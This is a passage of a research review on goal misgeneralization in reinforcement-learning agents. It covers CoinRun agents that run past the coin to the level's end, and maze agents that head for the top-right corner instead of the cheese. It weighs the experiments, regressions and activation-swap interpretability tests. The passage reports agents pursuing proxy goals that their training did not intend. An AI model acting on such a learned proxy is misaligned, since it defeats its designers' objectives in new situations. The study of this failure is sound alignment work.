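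In the conference paper, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent would touch it by accident. Their agent touched the visible coin slightly more often than this baseline. If the coin had no influence on the agent, the two rates should be the same apart from chance, so "mostly ignores the coin" is more accurate than "ignores the coin". The agent may have a weak tendency to go for a coin that is already close, or the coin's pixels may just affect when the agent jumps. The score is consistent with both explanations. An agent that was seeking the coin should beat the baseline by a wide margin, since the coin was always within reach.

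The gap of 3.63 percentage points in Armstrong and colleagues' test is harder to interpret. If the simple program also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.3 points, so the gap would be too large to be chance. But the simple program does not avoid enemies or lava, so the trained agent could get more coins just by surviving longer, which Armstrong and colleagues consider plausible. An invisible coin gives a cleaner comparison because hiding the coin doesn't make the agent worse at surviving. The percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable because the papers used different baselines.

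Armstrong and colleagues also looked at individual runs. In one, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is visible behind it. This run is weaker evidence than it seems. In training, the coin was always to the agent's right, so the agent had never seen a coin on its left or needed to turn back. The runs in which the agent passes a coin that was ahead of it are better evidence that it isn't seeking coins.

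### How few random coins change the result

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted capability failures and goal misgeneralization separately. Goal misgeneralization became less common as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose.

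*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 forum post by jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco, includes the same chart. A commenter, adamShimi, estimated from the chart that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels cut the rate of goal misgeneralization to about a third.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels has a surprisingly large effect, because a policy that only runs right would lose very little reward during training. If it picks up 59% of random coins by accident, like Armstrong and colleagues' agent, it misses the coin in 41% of 2% of episodes, or about 0.8% of all episodes. A policy that always reached the coin would earn less than 1% more reward, but this was enough for PPO to favour coin-seeking much more often, so the network can evidently learn to seek coins.

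adamShimi pointed out that the chart also shows deaths and stuck runs becoming more frequent as goal misgeneralization became rarer. He suggested that a few randomly placed coins might push the agent towards a more complicated strategy than it can yet carry out. A simpler possibility is that detours to the coin expose the character to more hazards. Either way, goal misgeneralization may have fallen partly because some agents died before they could run past the coin, so the fall doesn't mean an equal rise in coins collected.

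Varying the coin's position within a small part of each level also teaches the agent to seek it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin at a random position in the rightmost 20% of every level. At test time, the agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including the other 80%, where it had never seen one. The training levels therefore only need to separate the coin from the end of the level often enough for the difference to affect the reward, and don't have to cover every position where the coin might later appear.

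*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses Shah and colleagues' two agents to illustrate a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. The agent trained on ordinary levels runs to the end even when the coin is guaranteed, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with the coin in varied positions stops heading for the end when the coin is right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The two agents behave alike on ordinary levels, so an observer can tell them apart only by moving the coin.

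### Why moving right is easier to learn

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to move right because doing so takes only simple actions, pressing right as much as it can. They also say that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy for the real objective when the proxy is simpler, is easier to predict from the image, or gives frequent signs of progress while the real reward is rare.

The agent also learned to move right because CoinRun shows only part of a level at a time. The coin is out of view for much of an ordinary level, so the agent has to move right before it can see the coin. Once the coin appears, continuing right leads to it. Seeking the coin therefore requires everything that moving right requires, plus a response to the coin that brings no extra reward in training.

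This argument is less convincing for the maze agents. As adamShimi noted, reaching the top-right corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right, so the difference in simplicity between the proxy and the intended goal may be smaller.

### What the critic responds to

The critic could have learned to value the coin even though the actor ignores it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view.

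On average, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A perfect critic's estimate would also be higher there, because in training an agent at the end of the level is about to get the reward. But among images from the same stage, the coin made no significant difference to the estimate at any stage. An accurate critic would give a much lower estimate at the end of a level with no coin there, because reaching the wall earns nothing.

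"No significant difference" does not rule out a small effect. The averages also don't rule out that the coin raises the estimate in some images and lowers it in others. When jbkjr and Langosco plotted the critic's estimate through one run with a randomly placed coin, they thought it plausible but uncertain that the critic reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall.

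### The permeable wall

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent's learned goal as going to the end of the level, the usual summary of the result. The random-coin test fits this goal and "move right" equally well, because the end wall in an ordinary level stops the character from going further.

Langosco and colleagues tested these two descriptions by making the end wall permeable. An agent trying to be at the wall should stop there or come back after passing through, while one that just moves right should keep going. The agent kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, so its true rate of doing so is very likely above 97%.

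In the typical run that Langosco and colleagues plot, the critic's estimate peaks at around step 35, when the character is just to the left of the wall, so the agent walks away from the position where the estimate is highest. "Move right" predicts the actor's behavior, while the critic's output is better predicted by "be at the wall". Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that it is a proxy for the critic's objective, which is itself a proxy for getting the coin.

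The actor and critic can disagree because the critic influences the actor only during training. If PPO had trained on runs through a permeable wall, the critic's estimate would have fallen after the character passed through, with no reward to offset the drop. The advantage of moving right there would have been negative, and PPO would have made that action less likely. But the training levels had solid walls, and the coin ended the episode at about the same place, so PPO never trained on such runs.

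Langosco and colleagues take this as a warning that actor-critic agents in general could pursue the wrong goal even if their critics had learned the true value of every situation, because the actor can learn a proxy of its own. In that case, checking only the critic would not reveal the problem.

However, the experiment doesn't show which parts of the image the actor responds to. Episodes ended when the character got the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stay anywhere. An actor that had learned to approach walls on its right might also walk through a permeable one, then fail to turn round because it had never seen the end wall on its left. "Move right" is still the better short description of the agent's behaviour on both sides of the wall.

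### Attribution maps and their weakness

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image affect a network's output. For each pixel, they calculated the gradient of the critic's estimate, which measures how much the estimate would change if the pixel's value changed by a tiny amount. They averaged the results over the three colours, divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it slightly to make the pattern easier to see.

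The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin, the enemies and the saws also showed up occasionally.

The sign of the effect was often hard to interpret. A saw can kill the character, so it should lower the estimate, but in some maps the saw appeared to raise it. Langosco and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of the effect. They conclude from the maps alone that the wall appears more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

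A gradient also measures only the effect of changing a pixel very slightly, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing the whole coin. Comparing images with and without a coin tests the effect of removing it directly, so that comparison is the stronger evidence.

### Another CoinRun network with a coin detector

Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already studied the inside of a CoinRun agent and found features that seemed to detect coins. Their network and game differ from those of Langosco and colleagues in several ways:

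| | Langosco and colleagues | Hilton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Procgen CoinRun | Original CoinRun, with velocity shown in the image |
| Convolutional layers | 15, with residual connections | 5, without residual connections |
| Training steps | 200 million | About 2 billion |
| Actions | 15 | 9 |
| Weights | Public release unconfirmed | Public |

Hilton and colleagues simplified the network to make it easier to interpret. They mostly analyzed the third convolutional layer, where the features corresponded to objects in the game.

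Their attribution method, integrated gradients, works on this layer's activations instead of on pixels. Let *a* be the activations for an image, and let *F* be the rest of the network, from this layer to the critic's estimate. The method scales the activations from zero to *a* in ten steps, calculates the gradient of *F* at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each activation in *a* by its average gradient. The products add up to approximately *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), the change in the critic's estimate from the zero baseline, so each product is one activation's share of that change. Products calculated from the gradient at *a* alone generally don't add up to the change.

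They then used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few features. They interpreted each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. Some features responded to coins, others to saws, enemies moving left or long walls facing left. In one image, the network apparently misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin, and the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

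Hilton and colleagues tested some of these interpretations by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. When they removed the saw feature, the share of levels the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised failures due to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. But when the researchers made the saws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws. They report no such edit for the coin feature.

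Hilton and colleagues' positive attributions for coins don't show that the agent was seeking coins. The researchers point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total on ordinary levels, so only a level that separates the coin from the wall can show which version the network learned.

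jbkjr and Langosco put Hilton and colleagues' published agent into levels with random coins. It behaved like theirs: unless it ran into the coin by accident, it went past it to the end of the level. The failure therefore also occurs in a network with a different architecture and about ten times as much training.

jbkjr and Langosco also applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to these levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single feature was clearly a coin feature anymore. Several features responded to coins together with something else, such as saws or coloured ground. They concluded that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on its surroundings, but considered the results somewhat inconclusive.

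Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, raised two problems in the comments. The random-coin levels used the Procgen version of the game, which doesn't show velocity, so the coin's position wasn't the only thing unfamiliar to the network. jbkjr and Langosco had also used those levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions, so they could have missed a coin feature that had too little effect on the critic there. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effect on the altered ones. He still had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" was the best description of the agent's behaviour.

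The number of training levels also affects what researchers can find with such tools. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and the judges could interpret 4% to 53% of their features, depending on the judge and the training run. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels, and the judges could interpret 70% to 96% of their features. Hilton and colleagues suggest that features become interpretable when training is varied enough, but they call this highly unproven, partly because the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

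### Later studies of CoinRun agents

No later study is confirmed to have examined the weights of Langosco and colleagues' own CoinRun agents. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished online draft, studies a different agent that has a recurrent memory. It describes a second network that learns to imitate the game, which lets the researchers trace the causes of an action back through earlier steps. They also altered the agent's memory so that activity associated with saws became activity associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto saws much more often, but the draft gives no figures.

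*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies several visualization methods to five newly trained CoinRun agents. Each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, far less training than the original agent received. The new agents may have memorized their levels, so their visualizations are weak evidence of what the original agent learned.

In the most relevant later work, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let PPO-trained CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and compared several ways of deciding when to ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but when the decision relied on the agent's internal state, the agents asked for help only after making a mistake. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the internal state didn't represent the coin at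 all, which would explain why a coin in an unusual place didn't trigger a request. It is unconfirmed whether they used the original weights.

Their finding goes further than the behavioural tests, because an agent can ignore an object that its network still detects. Hilton and colleagues' agent may do this. It has a feature that responds strongly to coins on ordinary levels, but it runs past coins placed elsewhere.

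## When does the maze agent go to the cheese, and when to the corner?

The fixed-corner maze agent goes to the top-right corner wherever the cheese is. The region-5 agent gets the cheese in most mazes. It is most likely to get it when the cheese is close to the corner and a short walk from the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

### How far the cheese has to move in training

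After the fixed-corner experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a top-right region, varying the region's size from 1 to 16 across agents. They then tested every agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

Agents trained with larger regions did better on the test but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guarantees the reward once the cheese can be elsewhere.

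An agent can collect nearly all of the training reward by heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese once it gets close, without learning to seek cheese across the whole maze. Peli Grietzer points out in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023) that in almost every region-5 training maze with a decision square, that square is inside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Until the mouse gets there, the same route leads to both the corner and the cheese. Training therefore gave the agent almost no practice at leaving the corner route early.

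In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues' agent went for coins anywhere in the level, even though it was trained with the coin in the rightmost 20%. The difference may come from what the two agents see. CoinRun's view follows the character, so a coin halfway along a level looks much like a coin near the end. The maze agent sees the whole grid at once, so cheese in the bottom left of a large maze appears in a part of the image where it never appeared in training.

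Even the region-15 agent sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead of the cheese, according to the researchers' replies under Peli's post. A 15 × 15 region covers the whole maze in seven of Procgen's 12 maze sizes, so that agent often trained with cheese outside that corner.

### How often the region-5 agent gets the cheese

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 different seeds at random from the first million and ran the region-5 agent once in each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square, where the agent has no choice to make because the cheese is on the way to the corner. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, to study the agent's behavior outside its training conditions. This left 5,239 runs.

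The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that were kept, or about 3,740 runs. It does not ignore the cheese, although that is a fair description of the fixed-corner agent. The rate over all mazes is probably higher, because the discarded mazes were mostly easy.

The other 28.6% include runs in which the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the cheese, so their statistics are better evidence about when it gets the cheese than about when it goes to the corner. Each maze contributed only one run, and the agent's actions are partly random, so some outcomes were luck and no method could predict them all.

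### Predicting the outcome from the maze

If the agent chose between cheese and corner at random, the maze's layout wouldn't help predict its choice. To test this, Mini and colleagues measured 11 features of each maze. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the top-right square, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The last was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the 25 × 25 grid.

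They then used logistic regression, which turns several measurements into one probability. With three features *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, it computes

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃, and P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

The researchers fitted the coefficients *b* to 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the other 20%. They used ℓ₁ regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero.

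Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, so a useful feature has to beat that. Six of the 11 features did so on their own. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5 × 5 region, which predicted the outcome correctly 77.5% of the time. None of the four distances from the decision square to the top right beat 71.4%, so the mouse's distance from the corner at that square, taken alone, is of very little use for predicting whether it will get the cheese.

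A regression on all six useful features reached 84.1% accuracy. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, only three of the features had coefficients that always kept the same sign. A regression on those three alone reached 82.4% accuracy, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
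| Steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances is longer and the other two stay the same.

### One near cheese and one far cheese

Turning the coefficients into probabilities requires the units of the features, which neither the paper nor Peli's post gives. The units can't be maze squares. If they were, the first feature alone would subtract at least 7 from the intercept *b*₀ (1.355), because the cheese in this sample is always at least five squares from the top-right square. The predicted chance of getting the cheese would then be below 0.4% in every maze, but the agent actually got it in 71.4% of them.

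The software most likely standardised each feature first, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). This is common practice and gives sensible numbers. For a maze that is average on all three features, *z* is 1.355 and the predicted chance is 79%.

If the cheese is one standard deviation closer than average on every feature, *z* = 1.355 + 1.405 + 0.577 + 0.516 = 3.853, and the chance is 98%. If it is one standard deviation farther on every feature, *z* = 1.355 − 2.498 = −1.143, and the chance is 24%. With the other two features at their averages, changing the cheese's distance from the corner from one standard deviation closer than average to one farther lowers the chance from 94% to 49%.

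These percentages depend on the assumption about units and on coefficient sizes. Mini and colleagues call these sizes "contingent and unreliable" and put more weight on each coefficient's sign and on whether that sign stays the same across regressions.

### Distance from the corner

The strongest predictor of whether the mouse goes to the cheese is how close the cheese is to the top-right corner. In one maze from Mini and colleagues' original forum post, the mouse makes a four-step detour to reach cheese near that corner. In another, it doesn't make a two-step detour to reach cheese farther from the corner. A rule based only on the distance between mouse and cheese would predict the reverse.

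An agent that goes to the top right must be using some information about position. A commenter found this odd, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image, but zero-padding and the final linear layer still make position available to the network.

Another commenter suggested that the regression might be using a straight-line feature to approximate a curved relationship between other features. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, replied that he was quite confident the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner was not an artefact, and pointed to the two mazes. He didn't claim that the network computes this exact distance. The commenter then said he had meant the distance from the decision square to the top right, and didn't have the same doubt about the cheese's distance from the corner.

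The researchers also posted heatmaps of how often the agent found the cheese at each offset from the corner. The rate was close to perfect in the training region and fell nonlinearly with distance. But only large mazes have room for cheese far from the corner, and maze size was not among the 11 features. Some of the effect could come from large mazes being harder in other ways. For example, a small error in reading a corridor can send the agent down a long dead end.

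### Why straight-line distance is odd

Suppose the cheese is two squares from the decision square but behind a wall, and the shortest route to it takes 20 steps. The mouse can't walk through walls, so the straight-line distance is irrelevant. The network sees the whole maze, which is all the information it needs to work out the route.

The reward gives the agent no incentive to respond to straight-line distance. Discounting depends on the number of steps, so two pieces of cheese equally far along the corridors are worth the same, even if one is closer in a straight line. Even the number of steps should matter little, since ten extra steps reduce the discounted reward by only about 1%.

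Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after controlling for the number of steps. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The architecture makes this plausible, because convolutions easily compare neighbouring parts of the image, while tracing a winding corridor takes many such comparisons in a row.

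The evidence that the number of steps to the cheese matters is stronger. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the agent reliably became less likely to take the first step towards it. Looking at the first step rules out the explanation that longer routes just give the agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.98 and never recovered from a mistake would complete a 5-step route 90% of the time and a 30-step route only 55% of the time, even if it was heading for the cheese in both cases.

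Similar edits for straight-line distance were harder to make, and Peli describes experience with them as mixed and limited. When the researchers repeated the regression on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Peli writes that the researchers only "weakly believe" in the effect and that Turner regretted having made it a headline result. The later paper still presents the effect in the main text and gives the caution only in an appendix, so readers who skip the appendix will be too confident in it.

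### Correlated features

Dan Braun raised the main statistical objection, multicollinearity, in a comment on the original post. When two features rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. One may get a large coefficient and the other a small one, or even one with the wrong sign, and a slightly different sample could reverse them.

The problem is real here. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. A standard measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor,

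VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. A correlation of 0.886 gives *R*² ≈ 0.785 and a VIF of about 4.65, just above the warning level of 4 that the researchers use. At that value the uncertainty in each coefficient is about 2.2 times what it would be with uncorrelated features. The cheese's distance from the top-right square is almost independent of the other two, with a VIF of 1.05.

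The original post had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top right. Its coefficient was positive, so a mouse farther from the corner seemed more likely to go for the cheese. When used alone, however, it had a negative coefficient. The post describes this as confusing and as a suspected artefact.

Turner replied to Braun, agreeing that the fourth feature seemed to be an artefact but defending the other three because their signs were stable. The researchers had repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the features, and the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never changed sign. For the distance from the cheese to the corner, Mini and colleagues report no sign changes, while Peli mentions a few. A few would not be alarming, because the features include two nearly identical distances from the cheese to the top right, with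 variance inflation factors near 108, and a regression that uses both can easily give them opposite signs.

The paper and Peli's post also disagree on the sign of one coefficient. In the regression on all six features, the coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is +0.523 in the paper and −0.523 in the post. The paper lists this feature among those that never changed sign, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint.

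The fourth feature may matter more than the researchers suggest. Another commenter proposed that its sign is positive because a long walk to the corner makes the corner less attractive, so the agent is more likely to go to the cheese. Adding this feature and one other to the three stable ones raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.5%. Peli declines to interpret such gains because the extra features help only when their signs are the opposite of their signs when used alone, and because the gains aren't additive. That is reasonable for correlated data, but it doesn't show that the commenter was wrong.

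Stable signs only partly address Braun's objection. They show that a result isn't an accident of one sample or one choice of features, but they can't show that the network uses the feature. The hand-edited mazes give better evidence of whether it does, and that evidence is much stronger for the number of steps and the distance from the corner than for the straight-line distance to the cheese.

### The other maze networks

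Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression for the networks trained with regions of size 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes per network. The table gives the coefficients to two decimal places.

| Region size | Straight line, cheese to top-right square | Steps, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | −1.94 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.44 | −0.28 | −0.48 |
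| **5** | **−1.28** | **−0.35** | **−0.75** |
| 6 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −0.32 |
| 7 | −1.67 | −1.09 | −0.21 |
| 8 | −1.83 | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| 9 | −1.94 | −0.93 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −2.08 | −1.05 | −0.04 |
| 11 | −1.21 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 12 | −1.73 | −0.86 | 0 |
| 13 | −2.29 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 14 | −1.39 | −0.74 | 0.15 |
| 15 | −1.73 | −0.66 | −0.40 |

The number of steps and the distance from the corner have negative coefficients in all 13 networks. The straight-line distance to the cheese is again less consistent, with a coefficient that is negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. The region-5 row also shows why the researchers distrust coefficient sizes. In this smaller sample, the coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is about twice the size of the one for the number of steps, whereas in the sample of 5,239 runs it was slightly smaller.

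The coefficients describe which mazes a network misses the cheese in, not how often it misses overall. For example, the region-15 network has a larger coefficient for distance from the corner than the region-5 network does, even though agents trained with larger regions generally get the cheese more often.

The researchers left out the region-1 and region-2 networks because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The maze layout may explain why region-2 behaves like region-1 while region-3 does not. Mazes have a cell on every second square, so the top-right 2 × 2 squares contain the corner cell, the one or two openings that lead into it, and a square that is always wall. If the corner has one opening, an agent heading for the corner must reach any cheese in those squares. If it has two, the cheese is at worst one step beyond the corner. So going to the corner is still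 a nearly perfect strategy for region-2. A 3 × 3 region contains four cells, some of which can lie on a separate branch, so the agent has to respond to the cheese itself.

### One goal or several?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the region-5 network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. Turner connects this with shard theory, which he and others proposed. According to the theory, training gives an agent many small influences on its decisions, called shards, and each is strongest in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, moves towards the cheese earned reward when the cheese was near both the mouse and the corner. On this view, the agent should pursue the cheese less strongly as its distance from either one grows.

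A single, more complicated goal might also fit. Peli sketches an agent that gains value every turn for being near the top right and a fixed amount for being on the cheese's square, discounts the future, and doesn't know that taking the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would care about the two distances for which the evidence is strongest. The researchers doubted that this model would predict behaviour well in detail, but they hadn't tested it and said it deserved a fair chance.

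Statistics at the decision square can't show whether the agent changes its goal partway through a maze because, as Peli notes, such a change would be visible only in its behavior across several squares. The regression also doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped pursuing the cheese from one that got lost on the way, since it counts both as failures to reach it.

### What forecasters expected

Before publishing any results, Turner asked readers to predict them. The questions are in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), a forum post under Turner's username, TurnTrout. Among other things, Turner asked for a description of what the agent would do when the cheese was outside its training region. In an appendix, Turner asked for the probability that each of ten distances would matter after controlling for the others.

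The first two people to reply both expected a mix of corner-seeking and cheese-seeking, which is broadly what the researchers found. One of them had already discussed the results with the team, so their forecast is weaker evidence of how predictable the behaviour was.

Both forecasters did less well on the details. They expected a threshold, with the agent going to the cheese within a certain distance and to the top right beyond it, and one suggested a radius of about five squares. Peli reports that the effects of distance looked fairly smooth, but a logistic regression always produces a smooth curve, so the regression alone doesn't rule out a threshold. The forecaster who suggested five squares also expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter and distance through the maze not to, but the evidence now favours the reverse.

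The post also asked forecasters to divide 100% among three descriptions of the agent's goals. In a reply to TurnTrout, the forecaster who had talked with the team gave 10% to a single objective, 40% to several context-dependent goals, and 50% to "something else weirder". The other forecaster gave 0.5% to a single objective and 99% to something weirder, and said the answer for context-dependent goals depended on the definition.

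The researchers chose the middle answer, that the agent has several goals that depend on context. But they also wrote in their original post that its goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", and that they had at first dismissed as exceptions the mazes where it does neither, such as seed 0. So forecasters who predicted something weirder were not clearly wrong.

Turner predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after controlling for the number of steps, and testing this was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began. The first regression seemed to confirm the prediction, and the original post counted this as a success for shard theory. Of the three effects that the researchers kept, the effect of straight-line distance now has the least support.

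## Where does the maze network hold the location of the cheese?

The region-5 agent gets the cheese in most mazes, so its network must take the cheese's position from the image and pass it on to the layers that choose an action. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at the steering layer, about halfway through the network, have activations that mark where the cheese is. Overwriting a single activation in one of these channels often sends the mouse to another part of the maze. But the eleven channels don't carry everything the network uses to reach the cheese, and it is disputed whether they hold a goal or only information about the maze.

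### Eleven channels found by eye

Peli Grietzer found channel 55 while looking through the channels that differ between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Its activations were positive around the cheese (typically about 0.6) and negative elsewhere (usually about −0.2). He then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. According to Mini and colleagues' original forum post, this made the mouse reliably but only slightly less drawn to the cheese and didn't otherwise change its behaviour.

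The researchers then inspected all 128 channels for patterns that moved when the cheese moved. They picked out channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113, and called them the cheese-tracking channels.

They used no numerical threshold, so eleven is not an exact count. They would have missed a channel that marks the cheese faintly or in a pattern they didn't recognise by eye.

Channels like these are unsurprising in a convolutional network, because a filter that responds to cheese activates wherever the cheese is. These activations might not affect the mouse's behavior if later layers give them little weight. Showing that the network uses these channels therefore requires experiments that change their activations.

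One such experiment tested whether channel 55's negative values matter. The next residual block's convolutions can't use these values because a ReLU sets them to zero first, but the residual connection skips that ReLU and carries them to the third IMPALA block, where they could affect later computation. The researchers replaced all of channel 55 with −0.2 except for one large positive value at a spot they chose. The mouse was drawn to that spot about as much as when they changed only that one activation. It was slightly less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive values there. The exact pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little.

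### Swapping activations between mazes

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, the network should behave the same when their activations are replaced with those from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. This is the idea behind causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method tests a claim about what a part of a network computes by randomising everything that should not matter if the claim is true.

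Mini and colleagues ran the test in this way:

1. Take a maze and generate another one with different walls but with the cheese at the same position in the image.
2. Run the network on the other maze and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze as far as the steering layer, replace the eleven channels with the saved ones, and let the network finish.
4. Repeat with saved activations from a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

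They did this for 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If each maze supplied one case, the gap of 29 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Even a perfect set of cheese-tracking channels would score well below 100% in the first condition. The most likely action should stay the same if the mouse is already heading for the corner and the swapped-in cheese position is in the same direction. It should also stay the same if the new position is so far from the corner that the agent would ignore cheese there.

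The 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, since only the rest of the maze differed in those cases.

### A weaker result over the whole maze

In each of the first 30 mazes, the researchers also compared the action probabilities at every free square before and after the swap, then averaged the changes over the maze. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117. The forum post also compares two single channels, 55 and 52.

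| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---:|---:|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 only | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 only | 0.06% | 0.06% |

These numbers are much smaller than 40% and 11%, mainly because moving the cheese should change the mouse's direction on only a few squares. In a maze without loops, the first step towards the old cheese position differs from the first step towards the new one only on the direct route between them. The average also includes all the other squares, where the two first steps are the same.

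A 13 × 13 maze, for example, has 97 free squares. If a swap completely reversed the mouse's choice on one of them and changed nothing else, the average change would be about 1%. The same average could come from a 1% change on every square, which would hardly affect the mouse's route. Mini and colleagues point out that their statistic can't distinguish these cases. A commenter on the forum post suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there, so that unimportant squares would count less.

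The decision-square test has the opposite weakness, because a small shift in probability can change the most likely action. If the mouse goes up with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49, a shift of two percentage points is enough. The 40% therefore measures how often the preferred direction changed, but not how much the probabilities shifted.

The whole-maze test is useful despite the small numbers because its control, a set of random channels, shows that the eleven cheese-tracking channels are especially sensitive to the cheese's position. When the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, the average change was more than 40% larger for the cheese-tracking channels but about the same for the random ones.

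Mini and colleagues make a stronger claim, that these channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position. The decision-square test supports this claim, but the whole-maze test does not. Most of the whole-maze effect, 0.88% out of 1.26%, remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. That 0.88% was also larger than the corresponding effect of the random channels. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were right.

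The researchers' explanation is that they had probably picked channels with large effects on the mouse in general. Swapping channel 52 had much less effect than swapping channel 55, wherever the cheese was, which fits this explanation. But comparing two channels gives only weak evidence about all 128.

### Did the mouse go to the new position?

A changed action doesn't show that the mouse is heading for the swapped-in cheese position, because the swap also removes the activations that marked the real cheese. A mouse that stops responding to the real cheese usually goes to the corner.

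The paper's further examples don't settle this. They swap in activations from mazes with the cheese in the top-right or bottom-right corner. With top-right activations, the mouse goes to the top right, but it often goes there anyway. It also goes there in most of the examples with bottom-right activations, perhaps because the agent tends to ignore cheese so far from its usual place, or because the swap hid the real cheese. Sending the mouse somewhere it wouldn't otherwise go is better evidence that the channels direct it.

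### Steering the mouse with one activation

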